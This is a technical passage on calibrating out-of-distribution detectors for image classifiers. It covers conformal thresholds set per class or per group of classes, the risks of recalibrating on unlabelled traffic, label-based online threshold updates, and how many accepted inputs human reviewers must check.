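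Minimising the detection error also has a drawback, because it treats a one-percentage-point rise in the false-alarm rate and the same rise in the miss rate as equally bad. If 99% of inputs are ID, moving the threshold to lower the miss rate by one point at the expense of a one-point rise in the false-alarm rate adds 99 false alarms per 10,000 inputs and catches one more OOD input.

Using real OOD samples to set the threshold carries the same risk as tuning the 2018 detector on its own test datasets, because the threshold may work only for those inputs. It is safer to set the threshold with ID data and then use the OOD samples to estimate the miss rate for similar inputs. A high miss rate would be a reason to accept more false alarms or look for a different score. The false alarm guarantee would still hold for a new threshold calibrated on fresh ID data.

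### A threshold for each class

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate overall can have a much higher rate for some inputs. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives the extreme case of a method that meets a 90% guarantee exactly by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. With a Gaussian detector, rare classes are most at risk of frequent false alarms because their means are poorly estimated.

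Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can correct this. The detector has to use the predicted class because the true class of a new input is unknown. For each class, the operator applies the conformal rule to the calibration examples that the network assigns to it. The guarantee then holds among ID inputs with that prediction, but not among the true members of the class, because the network assigns some of them to other classes.

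Setting a separate threshold for each class requires much more calibration data. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. If each predicted class had 50, the rule would use the 49th-smallest distance, and the true false alarm rate for a class would range from about 0.5% to 10.6% by chance. The thresholds could easily introduce larger differences in false alarm rates between classes than they removed. Giving each of 1,000 classes the usual 1,000 examples would take a million held-out images, nearly as many as the network's training set.

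Grouping classes is a reasonable compromise. Twenty groups of 50 classes would have about 2,500 validation images each, enough to keep each group's true rate within about one percentage point of 5%. Grouping classes by their number of training examples would address the problem of rare classes most directly, as long as the operator forms the groups without looking at the calibration distances.

### Updating the threshold in use

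Recalibrating a deployed detector on recent traffic is dangerous without labels, because a threshold at the 95th percentile of recent scores always flags about 5% of the inputs, whatever they are. If a new product or a broken camera makes 20% of the traffic OOD, the detector can flag at most a quarter of those OOD inputs.

If the threshold is fixed, the share of flagged inputs rises when legitimate inputs drift or OOD inputs arrive. This rise is a warning, but it isn't enough to tell the two causes apart, so a person has to look at some of the flagged inputs.

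Vishwakarma and colleagues use such labels to adjust the threshold while the system runs. Their method limits the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts and, within that limit, accepts as many ID inputs as it can. They prove that the limit holds throughout, and they aim to use as few labels as possible. A conformal threshold instead controls the false alarm rate, without limiting the miss rate. In the Gaussian illustration, limiting misses to 5% would raise the false alarm rate to about 18%.

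*ASAT* (2025) extends the approach by updating the score as well as the threshold. Its guarantee must account for how earlier labels influence which inputs a person sees next. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the mix of inputs stays the same, and it covers new classes but not changes such as noise or lower resolution. To handle drift, it proposes monitoring for a change and starting again when one occurs, but leaves this to future work.

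People have to check some of the accepted inputs as well as the flagged ones, because any OOD inputs the detector missed are among those it accepted. If 1% of inputs are OOD, and the detector catches 81.6% of them and flags 5% of in-distribution inputs, about one accepted input in 500 is OOD. A reviewer checking accepted inputs at random would need to check roughly 50,000 to find 100 misses.
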